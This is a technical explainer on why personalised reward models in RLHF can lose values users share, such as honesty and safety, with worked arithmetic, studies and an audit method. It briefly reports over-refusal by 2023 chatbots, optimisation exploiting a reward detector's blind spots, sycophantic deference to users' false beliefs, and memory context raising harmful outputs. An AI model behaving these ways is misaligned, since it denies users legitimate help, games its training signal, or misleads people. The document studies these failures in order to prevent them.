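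CoPe limits this effect by considering only tokens whose probability under the personal model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. In the example, any fraction above 0.30 would exclude the false answer. But a threshold chosen to prevent nonsense could easily be lower, because the false answer is fluent.

Bu and colleagues tested CoPe on headlines, titles, abstracts, reviews and other writing. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with what the user actually wrote, was on average 5.67% higher than that of the same kind of personal model without the contrast. This metric would not reveal a loss of truthfulness. A developer using the method for factual answers could set α to zero whenever a protected value is at stake.

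### Restoring the shared part

The most direct remedy is to optimise for the full reward, with the common term added back. In the example, this keeps the honest answer at 96% or more at every penalty strength in the table. The remedy requires an accurate estimate of the common term, because optimisation amplifies errors in that term as well.

It can also count a value twice. With a penalty strength of 1 and no initial preference between the answers, the full reward makes the model choose the honest one 88% of the time, as often as the first person would. If the model initially favours the honest answer by 9 to 1, this rises to 99%. Few people would object to extra honesty, but extra caution makes a chatbot less useful. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, though he attributes such refusals to the developers' data guidelines and deployment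 settings as well as to training.

Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that prevents optimisation from making a bad behaviour more common than it was in the reference model. Applied to false answers, it subtracts this amount from the reward of each one:

deduction = penalty strength × ln(M_false / M_honest).

M_false is the average of e^(reward / penalty strength) over the reference model's false answers, and M_honest is the same average over its honest answers. If the result is negative, no deduction is needed. In the two-answer example, the deduction is one point at every penalty strength, and it returns the odds to 9 to 1. In the example with rare, appealing falsehoods, the deduction is zero at a penalty strength of 2 and 1.42 points at 0.25.

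Among all the models that meet this condition, the corrected one is closest to the one the user's reward alone would have produced, so the correction gives up as little personalisation as possible. The correction doesn't fix the reference model's existing faults, including the 10% of its answers that were false. Calculating a separate deduction for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single deduction for all prompts, which prevents an increase only on average.

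The main drawback is that training needs a reliable detector of the bad behaviour. Suppose a detector misses one false answer in five, and false answers score one point higher than true ones before the deduction. At a penalty strength of 0.25, the false answers it misses become so common that 57% of all answers are false. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit a detector's systematic errors in this way. They did not test their correction, but cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N sampling less sycophantic.

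### Floors on protected values

Developers can set a minimum level for a protected value and let training find the deduction that achieves it, instead of choosing the deduction themselves. Safe RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises, trains one model on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harm. It then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a version for several values, in which each protected value has a minimum level and the user's own weights determine the trade-offs among the rest. For the four people, honesty would have a minimum level, and formality and length would depend on the user.

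Suppose the floor requires honest answers 95% of the time. To meet it, the first person's reward would need an honesty bonus of 1.75 points at a penalty strength of 1, or 1.19 points at 0.25. The third person dislikes formality, so the individual part of their reward already favours the honest, informal answer. At a penalty strength of 1, the model gives them honest answers 96% of the time without a bonus. A floor therefore changes the model only for users whose tastes would otherwise push honesty below the minimum, and those users get answers that suit their tastes less well.

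A floor on an average can hide failures. If a model is honest 99% of the time on nine tenths of prompts, it can meet a 95% floor while being honest only 59% of the time on the remaining tenth, which might all be medical questions or come from one group of users. Developers can set separate floors for important topics and groups, but they need enough data to check each one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the finished model is to stay within its limit on harm, and proposes a method that does. That guarantee is only as good as the model that measures harm, which could miss the harms everyone recognises if a developer trained it on disputed pairs alone.

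Retraining a language model for every user would also be expensive. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and harm as it generates text. This would suit personalisation, because one model could apply the same floor for everyone while adapting to each user's tastes.

### Filters and fixed rules

A single safety model can instead check the finished answers for all users, whatever their personal rewards. Lambert mentions Llama Guard and WildGuard, which screen prompts and responses. Developers can add such a filter without retraining anything.

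How well a filter works depends on how often the model behind it answers honestly. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of false answers and mistakenly blocks 2% of honest ones. If 90% of the model's answers are honest, 99% of those that get through are honest. If strong optimisation has reduced the honest share to 14%, the filter blocks 82% of all answers, and about a quarter of the rest are still false. A filter is therefore a useful extra safeguard but a poor substitute for a sound reward. Falsehoods are also hard to catch. A filter can often detect instructions for a weapon from the text alone, but it may need outside evidence to detect that a confident medical claim is wrong.

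Developers can also write down rules and train the model to follow them regardless of the user's preferences. Anthropic uses a written constitution to train its Claude models. In the method Lambert describes, a language model judges which of two responses better follows a principle from the constitution, such as truthfulness, and its choices become training data. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which states how its models should behave, and has trained reasoning models such as o1 to consult its written policies.

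Rules of this kind don't depend on variance between people. The principle of truthfulness, for example, applies to every pair in which one response is more truthful, whether or not annotators would disagree about it. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent, so a developer could afford thousands of extra AI comparisons between honest and false answers.

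Lambert describes human data as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI data as consistent but biased. If the judging model scores a confident tone as truthfulness, the error will recur throughout the data, and collecting more won't help. Fixed rules also override users who sincerely disagree, so the developer needs a better justification than the convenience of one rule.

Some developers now score responses with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. Lambert shows a rubric that labels some criteria as hard rules and others as principles. A developer could include "makes no false claims" as a hard rule in every rubric and let each user's preferences determine the criteria for style. This would limit personalisation without requiring everyone to receive the same answer.

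### TriAlign

*TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a personalised model to give everyone the same facts. It builds on evidence that a model's accuracy can depend on who appears to be asking. In one study it cites, the same model answered 62% of questions correctly for supporters of Barack Obama and 54% for supporters of Donald Trump.

TriAlign generates answers to the same question for eight simulated people from different social groups, shows the model where the answers disagree, and lets it revise them over up to four rounds. Each answer's reward is

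truth + a × fit to the person's preferences − b × |truth − average truth across the groups|.

The weights a and b set how much preferences and consistency count. The truth term comes from an answer key, so it is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on what people choose. The developer supplies this shared term directly. A further adjustment gives more weight to groups that do badly.

The last term needs care because it measures consistency, not accuracy. It is zero when all eight answers are wrong. With b = 1 and preferences left out, one correct answer and seven wrong ones have a total reward of −0.75, which is worse than the zero for eight wrong answers. Giving consistency too much weight could therefore discourage the first correct answer.

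Nguyen and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion parameters and measured its accuracy with and without a request for a particular style:

| Test | Original model | Original, style requested | TriAlign | TriAlign, style requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 47.7% | 32.8% | 51.1% | 46.7% |
| StereoSet (stereotypes) | 46.0% | 31.7% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 76.7% | 75.2% | 80.5% | 83.1% |
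| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.2% | 73.0% | 79.8% | 85.3% |

When asked for a style, the original model lost about 15 points in mathematics and TriAlign lost about four. TriAlign also matched people's preferences slightly better than the original model on all four tests, so the gain in accuracy didn't reduce personalisation.

Some of the improvement comes from training on similar questions, because ordinary fine-tuning reached 66.8% on StereoSet and 79.0% on TruthfulQA when no style was requested. Results for consistency are also mixed. On MMLU-Pro, when a style was requested, TriAlign's worst-served group scored 7.4 points below the average, compared with 8.1 for the original model and 2.1 for a competing method.

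Nguyen and colleagues simulated the people and used GPT-4o both to create the preference labels and to judge how well the answers fitted them. They did not test a variance-based reward, so we can't tell from their study whether TriAlign would fix one. The study does show that developers can train for truth and personal style together when they have an answer key, but many of the questions people ask a chatbot don't have one.

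### The unanimity condition

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, unanimity (or Pareto optimality) requires that if every voter prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B. This condition seems to rule out the loss of shared values, and every standard voting method satisfies it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that common ways of learning a reward can violate unanimity, even when every annotator ranks all the responses.

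Their theorem covers linear rewards, which are sums of weights times features, fitted with the Bradley-Terry penalty or a broad class of similar ones. The proof constructs six responses, and we can follow it with a slightly adapted example. Two thirds of annotators give length and accuracy a weight of 1 each. The other third give length a weight of −1 and don't care about accuracy. They start with three responses:

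| Response | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks the responses A, B, C and the smaller group ranks them C, B, A. Every pair therefore splits two to one in favour of the larger group's order, and the best-fitting scores are equally spaced. A and B differ by one unit of length, while B and C differ by one unit of length and one of accuracy. The two score gaps can be equal only if accuracy has zero weight.

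We now add a near copy of each response. Each copy is 0.01 units shorter than its original, and the copy of C is also 0.02 units more accurate. Everyone prefers the copy of C to C itself. The larger group prefers it because the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of length, and the smaller group prefers it because it is shorter. But the best fit to all six responses has a weight of about 0.46 on length and 0.02 on accuracy, so it scores the copy slightly below C.

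Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why this happens. When people disagree about a pair, any large difference in score incurs a heavy penalty from one side or the other, so disputed pairs limit how large the weights can be. Within that limit, training chooses the weights that most reduce the total penalty, which favours common pairs and pairs with large differences. The two options in the example's unanimous pair differ so little that ranking them wrongly gives a penalty of 0.695, compared with 0.693 for a tie.

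The problem can still occur with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of a fixed size. They also prove that linear rewards satisfy unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions equally, every pair differs by the same amount, and at least two voters want different things. Real data never look like this, but the result suggests that developers could reduce violations by balancing their comparisons.

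Ge and colleagues instead design a voting rule that considers only rankings consistent with every unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that produced fewer violations than the Bradley-Terry model on both synthetic and real data.

This failure differs from the loss of shared values in variance-based methods. Halpern and colleagues class it as a problem caused by restricting the form of the reward. It can happen even when a developer keeps every unanimous pair and never looks at variance. The annotators in the example also don't share a value, since the smaller group doesn't care about accuracy and prefers the copy for a different reason. When everyone gives honesty the same weight, as the four people do, jointly fitting each person's weights recovers it.

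Averaging those individual weights also preserves unanimous preferences. If everyone's weights put A ahead of B, the average weights do too, because the average of positive leads is positive. In the example with six responses, the average weights are 1/3 on length and 2/3 on accuracy, which correctly put the copy of C ahead of C.

Subtracting the average person from each user removes this guarantee. The leads in the individual parts that remain must average to zero for every pair of responses. So even when everyone prefers A to B, either all the individual parts score the two equally, or at least one ranks B first. A more flexible model or better-balanced comparisons can't change that, because it follows from the subtraction.

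## Testing whether shared values survived

Developers usually judge a personalised reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs on which it picks the response the user preferred. Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Suppose model X gets 80% of disputed pairs right but only 50% of unanimous ones, no better than guessing, while model Y gets 78% of disputed pairs right and 98% of unanimous ones.

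| Test set | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 disputed pairs | 80% | 78% |
| 900 disputed pairs and 100 unanimous ones | 77% | 80% |

X scores higher than Y on any test where less than 4% of the pairs are unanimous. Above 4%, Y scores higher, but a developer can't tell from a three-point lead that X is guessing about everything people agree on. To find that out, the developer has to score the unanimous pairs separately from the rest.

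Some benchmarks can't show whether shared values survived. *Personalized RewardBench* tests how well a response suits the user, not its general quality. Human raters gave the better-suited response an average of 0.97 out of 1 on the user's criteria and the other response 0.12. The pairs therefore test personal taste well, but a model that no longer favored honesty could still rank first.

### Safety and reasoning after personal fine-tuning

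Dong and colleagues looked for damage outside the users' own preferences, which they call a "personalization tax". They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on PersonalLLM, TL;DR and P-SOUPS, the three datasets in which they had measured disagreement. They mainly trained a separate model for each user, but for comparison they also trained one model for everyone on the same data. They then tested the models on RewardBench, whose labels don't come from these users.

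| Accuracy on RewardBench | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety* | | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Separate model for each user | 88% | 93% | 82% |
| One model for everyone | 83% | 87% | 70% |
| *Reasoning* | | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Separate model for each user | 83% | 84% | 77% |
| One model for everyone | 75% | 83% | 58% |

According to the paper's abstract, personalisation can cause "up to 20% safety misalignment". The separate models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, both on P-SOUPS, and lost nothing on TL;DR. Safety fell by 22 points in two other models trained on P-SOUPS. One was the model for everyone, and the other received the user's ID along with the prompt. The second model predicted that user's choices correctly only 50% of the time, so it had learned nothing useful about individuals.

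The results fit the idea that missing unanimous pairs cause the loss, but they are weak evidence for it. Every pair in P-SOUPS is disputed, and its separate models lost the most safety. PersonalLLM has the next highest share of disputed pairs and the next largest loss, and TL;DR has the lowest share and the smallest loss. With only three datasets, however, chance alone would produce this order one time in six. The datasets also differ in subject matter, in how their creators obtained the responses, and in whether the users were people.

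The single model for everyone is stronger evidence, and it suggests a cause other than personalisation. It wasn't personalised, yet it lost more safety than the separate models on all three datasets. Forgetting during fine-tuning, which can happen whatever the new data are about, could explain much of the loss. P-SOUPS would be especially harmful to a single model, because its users contradict one another on every pair and their pooled choices are close to noise.

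Variance weighting also could have had little effect here, because fitting separate models involves no comparison between people. Any missing agreement was therefore missing from the data.

Synthetic users make the results harder to interpret. The choices in P-SOUPS are not about safety, and the reward models that stand in for users in PersonalLLM may not rank safe and unsafe responses the way RewardBench does. A personal model that perfectly copied one of these reward models could lose points on safety even if it kept every value its user held. TL;DR's users are human, but safety rarely matters in the summaries they judged.

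Li and colleagues' method, which trains a common term alongside the personal ones, predicted users' choices best on all three datasets, but Dong and colleagues reported no safety scores for it. If it had preserved more safety than the separate models did, that would have been evidence that a shared term protects shared values.

### Wrong answers when the prompt describes the user

Many commercial assistants personalise their answers by putting the user's preferences or past conversations into the prompt, without training anything for each user. Several recent tests found that personalising this way makes answers less accurate or less safe, which can look like evidence that shared values were lost.

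Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called PERG in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*. They asked 14 models multiple-choice questions with known answers, with and without a relevant user preference in the prompt, such as a wish for short explanations. They then took the questions each model answered correctly without the preference and measured the share it got wrong with it, which they called the "breakage rate". It was 5% for GPT-4.1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 26% for the much smaller Mistral-7B. Newer models may do better.

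No model in this test learned weights from people's choices, so a variance rule can't have caused the errors. Okite and colleagues suggest that a request for brevity can cut off reasoning a hard question needs. On short questions about common misconceptions, however, requests for context or practical examples did more harm than requests for brevity. Having the 70-billion-parameter Llama answer the question first and adapt the answer to the user in a later step reduced this interference, lowering its rate of answers that were wrong or ignored the preference from 9.0% to 6.5%.

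Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, built PFQABench, which has 500 factual questions and 500 questions that depend on the user's history. They tested three models with four ways of adding that history to the prompt, and accuracy on the factual questions was between 9% and 40%. They then tested a repair that detects when the history may be distorting the facts and cancels its effect inside the model. This raised accuracy to 75% or more in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method. The models therefore still had most of the knowledge, but the history was interfering with their answers.

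Sun and colleagues chose the factual questions to make this likely. Each resembles something in the user's past conversations, but those conversations don't contain the answer. The standard prompt also told the model to answer from the relevant chat history. A model that followed this instruction would look for the answer in conversations that don't contain it, which is enough to explain many of the errors.

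One of the four methods was a version of Difference-aware Personalization Learning, which describes a user by contrast with other people. If leaving out what people share were the main problem, this method should have done worst. Averaged over the three models, it got 27% of the factual questions right, and the other three methods got between 20% and 26%. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt also included everything the user had said, but the result doesn't support the variance explanation.

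In a further experiment, small language models played students and larger ones played teachers. Students answered 10.5% less accurately on average after lessons from a teacher with access to a personal history. Shorter lessons could also have caused this drop, because the ordinary teacher had to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised one had to answer concisely from the chat history.

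The evidence on safety is similar. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, introduced PS-Bench, which sends identical harmful requests to an assistant with and without memories of a user's ordinary life. They combined five models with five memory systems, and the rate of harmful responses rose in every combination:

| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
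| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

The relative increases range from 15.8% to 243.7%. Guo and colleagues attribute them to the assistant misreading the user's intentions. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's hiking trips may treat a request for dangerous instructions as a question about campfires.

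One experiment added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, to the user's history. Harmful responses increased mainly for requests related to that theme and stayed level or fell for others. If the model had stopped avoiding harm in general, harmful responses should have increased for all kinds of requests, so this pattern is good evidence that misleading context was the cause. These systems, too, had no learned preference weights that could have lost a shared value.

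*PrefDisco* (2025) reports a broader loss of quality. When models tried to discover a user's preferences and adapt their reasoning, 29.0% of the attempts were worse than a generic answer, and mathematical reasoning got worse throughout. These models also learned no preference weights.

Deference to the user is another possible cause. A model that has learned to agree with people may repeat a user's false belief even if its reward gives honesty plenty of weight, because the reward also gives weight to agreement. This differs from the case of misleading context, where the user's history contains nothing false.

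These tests are weak evidence about variance-based preference learning, because another explanation fits the results of each test better. They are still useful to anyone who runs a personalised assistant, since users get the wrong answer whatever the cause.

### The closest direct test

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, studied users who have different goals but share a safety rule. Each user's reward has a personal part and a shared part, which is a large penalty for anything unsafe. Lin and Brown call a pair "consistent" if every user ranks it the same way.

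An ordinary reward model provably keeps the shared rule if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Suppose each sequence of behaviour has 10 steps, and a user's tastes can add or subtract at most one point at each step. Two sequences can then differ by at most 20 points of taste. If one unsafe step subtracts more than 20 points, every user prefers every safe sequence to every unsafe one. Because users agree on these pairs, a single reward model with unlimited data ranks them correctly.

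Lin and Brown then trained a model with the same kind of encoder as VPL. Their simulated users controlled robots in six tasks. The users had different goals, such as how fast to run, but all wanted to avoid the same unsafe areas or speeds. The system learned behaviours that suited these users, then combined those behaviours to pursue new goals, guided by a reward that ignored safety. It committed about 3% as many safety violations as a system that learned from the new reward alone. On the new goals it scored 0.93, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a system told the true safety rule scores 1.

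A small language test used one question and three types of response, with a safe and a harmful version of each. One simulated user supplied 80% of the data and a second supplied the other 20%. The trained system had a safety cost of zero, compared with 0.24 for a system that accounted only for the task.

These results support the arithmetic for joint fitting when people share one value and disagree about others, a case that Barreto and colleagues' experiment left open. Personalisation by itself didn't remove the shared value, because the training data contained pairs of safe and unsafe behaviour that all the users ranked alike. Lin and Brown did not train a second system without those pairs, so their results don't show how much safety it would have lost. The users were also simulated, and a penalty large enough to outweigh every taste is easier to learn than most human values.

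In a further test, they reversed a share of the users' choices at random. As that share grew, the system became less safe, but its performance on the tasks hardly changed. A developer who measured only task performance would have missed the drop in safety.

*WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on ordinary conversations between people and chatbots, and adds examples in which refusing was the right response. When the model was retrained without those examples, its score on requests it should refuse fell by 60%. The examples weren't chosen for removal based on how much users agreed, so this doesn't test variance weighting, but it does show how badly a reward model can do on one value when developers leave out the comparisons that teach it.

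### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test would use the same users, starting model and amount of training, and change only two things: whether the data include unanimous pairs, and whether the reward keeps the shared part of people's weights. This gives four models. The arithmetic from the four-person example predicts how likely each of them would think the first person is to prefer an honest, informal answer to a false, formal one:

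| Training data | Shared part kept | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 88% | 27% |
| Disputed pairs only | 48% | 25% |

The left column shows the effect of filtering the data, and the top row shows the effect of subtracting the average person. After a developer subtracts the average, restoring the unanimous pairs hardly helps.

Removing pairs also leaves less training data, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to agreement. The experimenter should replace the removed pairs with other disputed pairs, so that all four models train on the same number of comparisons. Each model should have several training runs, because results vary from run to run.

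A fifth model would serve as a control for forgetting. It would start from the same point and train on the same number of comparisons as the personalised models, but about something impersonal, such as which of two summaries covers a text more fully. If its accuracy on honesty falls as far as theirs, the drop comes from fine-tuning in general.

The experiment's design can rule out the remaining explanations. If the reward model receives a user's weights but no text about that user, the prompt can't contain a misleading history. If the users' earlier choices concern only style, they contain no false beliefs for the model to reproduce.

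| Cause | Where the loss should appear |
|---|---|
| Variance weighting | In models trained without unanimous pairs or without the shared part |
| Forgetting | In all five models, including the impersonal one |
| Misleading context | Only when the prompt contains text about the user |
| Deference | Mainly when the user has stated a false belief |

Several causes may act together. If the honesty score falls by 4 points in the impersonal model and by 15 in the model trained on disputed pairs, forgetting could account for about 4 of the 15 points, and the filter for most of the rest.

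The test set doesn't have to be large. With 400 honesty pairs, a drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% is 2.7 times its standard error, even if each model is tested on different pairs. Using the same pairs for every model makes the comparison more precise. Collecting the data is harder, because several identifiable people must judge each pair, and each person must give enough answers for the experimenter to estimate their individual weights.

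### Building a set of unanimous pairs

A developer with a finished system can't wait for this experiment, but can still check whether the system has kept its users' shared values. The audit starts with a separate test set for each protected value. The developer should set each one aside before any filtering and keep its pairs out of the training data.

To test whether honesty survived, the developer writes pairs of responses in which one is honest and the other contains a falsehood. People then judge the pairs with the errors marked, so that nobody chooses a falsehood without noticing it. The reward model receives the same responses without the marks.

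Perfect agreement is too strict a standard for a large panel. If ten people all have a weight of 3 on honesty, all ten pick the honest response only 62% of the time, because each person occasionally picks the other one. The honest response gets at least nine votes 92% of the time, so requiring only nine of ten to agree keeps nearly all the good pairs.

The set needs two kinds of pairs. In some, the responses should be as similar as possible apart from the protected value. In the rest, the worse response should have a trait that many users like, such as a formal tone or a confident manner.

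The second kind is essential because a model can pass the easier test even when a value has been weakened. In the four-person example, a model trained only on disputed pairs still always scores an honest answer above an otherwise equal false one. But for the first person, it scores a false, formal answer above an honest, informal one.

Predicted probabilities can also show that a shared value has weakened. If 95% of people choose the honest answer but the model predicts 73%, honesty has lost much of its weight in the model, even though the model ranks the two answers correctly.

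### Accuracy by value and by user

The developer then calculates accuracy separately for each value, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. A model that gets 98% on nine protected values and 50% on honesty still averages 93%.

Averages over users can be just as misleading. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the ordinary reward model predicted the choices of PersonalLLM's eight users 72% of the time on average, but only 35% of the time for the user who disagreed most with the others. VPL had the same accuracy as the ordinary model for every user, to the nearest percentage point. This suggests that VPL was not adapting to individual users, which the average alone would not reveal.

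A reward model can score the same pair for thousands of users with little computation, so the developer doesn't need a new answer from each of them. The test assumes that the users hold the value, though. When a model ranks a false answer first for one person, the developer should check that person's choices between honest and false answers. If the person prefers flattering false answers, the ranking isn't evidence of a fault in the model, although the developer may still decide that the system should be honest with them.

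### Counting reversals

An adapted version of PERG's breakage rate shows whether personalisation caused the errors, which accuracy doesn't show. The developer takes the unanimous pairs that a model without personalisation ranks correctly and counts how many of them the personalised model ranks incorrectly.

Suppose the ordinary model gets 96 of 100 honesty pairs right and the personalised one gets 90, so accuracy drops by six points. If both models get the same 88 pairs right, personalisation reversed eight correct rankings and corrected two wrong ones. The reversal rate is 8 out of 96, or 8.3%. The eight reversed pairs are worth reading because they may have something in common, such as a false answer that is especially well written.

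This comparison works only if the ordinary model has kept the shared value. If a developer trained it on the same disputed pairs, there may be few reversals because both models have lost the value, which is why the accuracy check comes first.

A small set of test pairs can't rule out rare failures. With 100 pairs and no reversals, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). With 300 pairs and no reversals, it could be as high as 1%. Even 1% may be too high for a system that gives medical advice to a million people.

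### The same prompts for different users

So far the audit has covered scores for responses written in advance. The next step is to send the complete assistant the same prompts under different user profiles, including an empty one. The facts in its answers should stay the same across profiles, though the wording may change.

The profiles should describe users with opposite tastes. If accuracy drops for users who like confident answers but not for those who like cautious ones, the taste for confidence is probably outweighing honesty. If accuracy drops with every profile, including those that mention only hobbies, the extra text itself may be the cause.

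Guo and colleagues' results suggest including harmless memories that are close in theme to the harmful requests, because unrelated memories had little effect. Some factual questions should resemble the user's past conversations, as in PFQABench. A few profiles should contain a false belief, to test for deference.

Some answers will change by chance. Suppose a model always answers 80% of questions correctly and picks at random between two options, one of them correct, on the rest. It gets 90% right the first time. When asked again with the same prompt, it gets 5.6% of the questions it first answered correctly wrong, about the same as GPT-4.1's breakage rate in PERG. The developer should therefore run the empty profile twice and look for changes beyond those that appear between the two runs.

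### Repeating the audit after optimisation

A model can still fail after being trained with a reward model that passed its tests. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its tests predicted well how a reward model would perform in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results, which also depended on the training set-up.

Personalised rewards seem to be less predictable still. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, used them to guide a language model as it wrote, by adding the reward to the model's own score for each possible next token. They then checked whether this combined score ranked a user's preferred response above the rejected one. On the TL;DR data, the results were:

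| Method | Reward model alone | Guiding the language model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE | 82.6% | 81% |
| Small separate network for each user, started from the average | 77.8% | 53% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60% to 61% |
| Language model with no reward | – | 62% to 65% |

Two reward models with similar accuracy could have very different effects, and VPL's guidance gave worse results than no guidance. The correlation between the two rankings of methods was only 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In a second test, methods whose reward models differed by 20 points in accuracy produced text of almost the same quality.

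Rezk and colleagues measured fit to individual tastes rather than to shared values, but there is no reason to expect a value such as honesty to carry over more reliably. Cai and colleagues also warn that a language model can more easily exploit errors in a personalised reward, because the reward comes from few answers on a narrow range of subjects.

The developer should therefore repeat the tests on the finished model, with the same strength of optimisation that users will get. Besides checking how the model ranks the old pairs, the developer needs to generate new responses and count the false or harmful ones, because optimisation can produce appealing false answers that nobody thought to include in those pairs. An answer key is enough for questions with known answers, but others need human fact-checkers or a detector that wasn't used in training. If the model fails, the developer can apply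 the floors and corrections for optimisation, then repeat the audit.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

The pattern of errors indicates where the shared value went missing. For the first person in the four-person example, these are the predicted probabilities of preferring the honest answer:

| Fault | Answers equal apart from honesty | False answer is more formal | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
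| None | 95% | 88% | None |
| Data: only disputed pairs | 73% | 48% | Everyone, but most of all those whose tastes favour the false answer |
| Features: nothing represents honesty | 50% | 27% | Everyone |
| Fitting: shrinkage towards zero after five answers about formality | 50% | 42% | Users who have given no answers about honesty |

A fault in the data usually weakens a value without removing it. The model ranks easy pairs correctly but with too little confidence, and it fails when taste favors the response that goes against the value. The developer can confirm the cause by retraining with the unanimous pairs restored. If the gap between 73% and 95% closes, the filter caused it.

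Missing features and poor fitting can both produce ties between honest and false answers. To tell them apart, the developer can ask a few users ten questions about honesty and fit their weights again. With the shrinkage formula used earlier, the first person's weight on honesty rises from 0 to 1.5, and the probability in the harder case rises from 42% to 76%. If no feature represents honesty, the new answers have no effect because the model has no honesty weight to adjust.

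Subtracting the average person gives the same 50% and 27% for everybody as a missing feature does. To tell the two problems apart, the developer can ignore the personal weights and fit a single new set to everyone's choices between honest and false answers. If the new weights predict those choices well, the features are intact and the developer only has to add the average back. If no weights can predict them, the model needs a new feature for honesty.

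When the reward model passes every test and the finished assistant still gives false answers, the developer can remove the user's profile from the prompt. If the errors disappear, the profile was causing them, either by distracting the assistant or by leading it to defer to the user. If they remain, the developer can try weaker optimisation. If that makes the assistant honest again, it was exploiting something in the reward that the test pairs did not cover, and its false answers are useful for writing new pairs.
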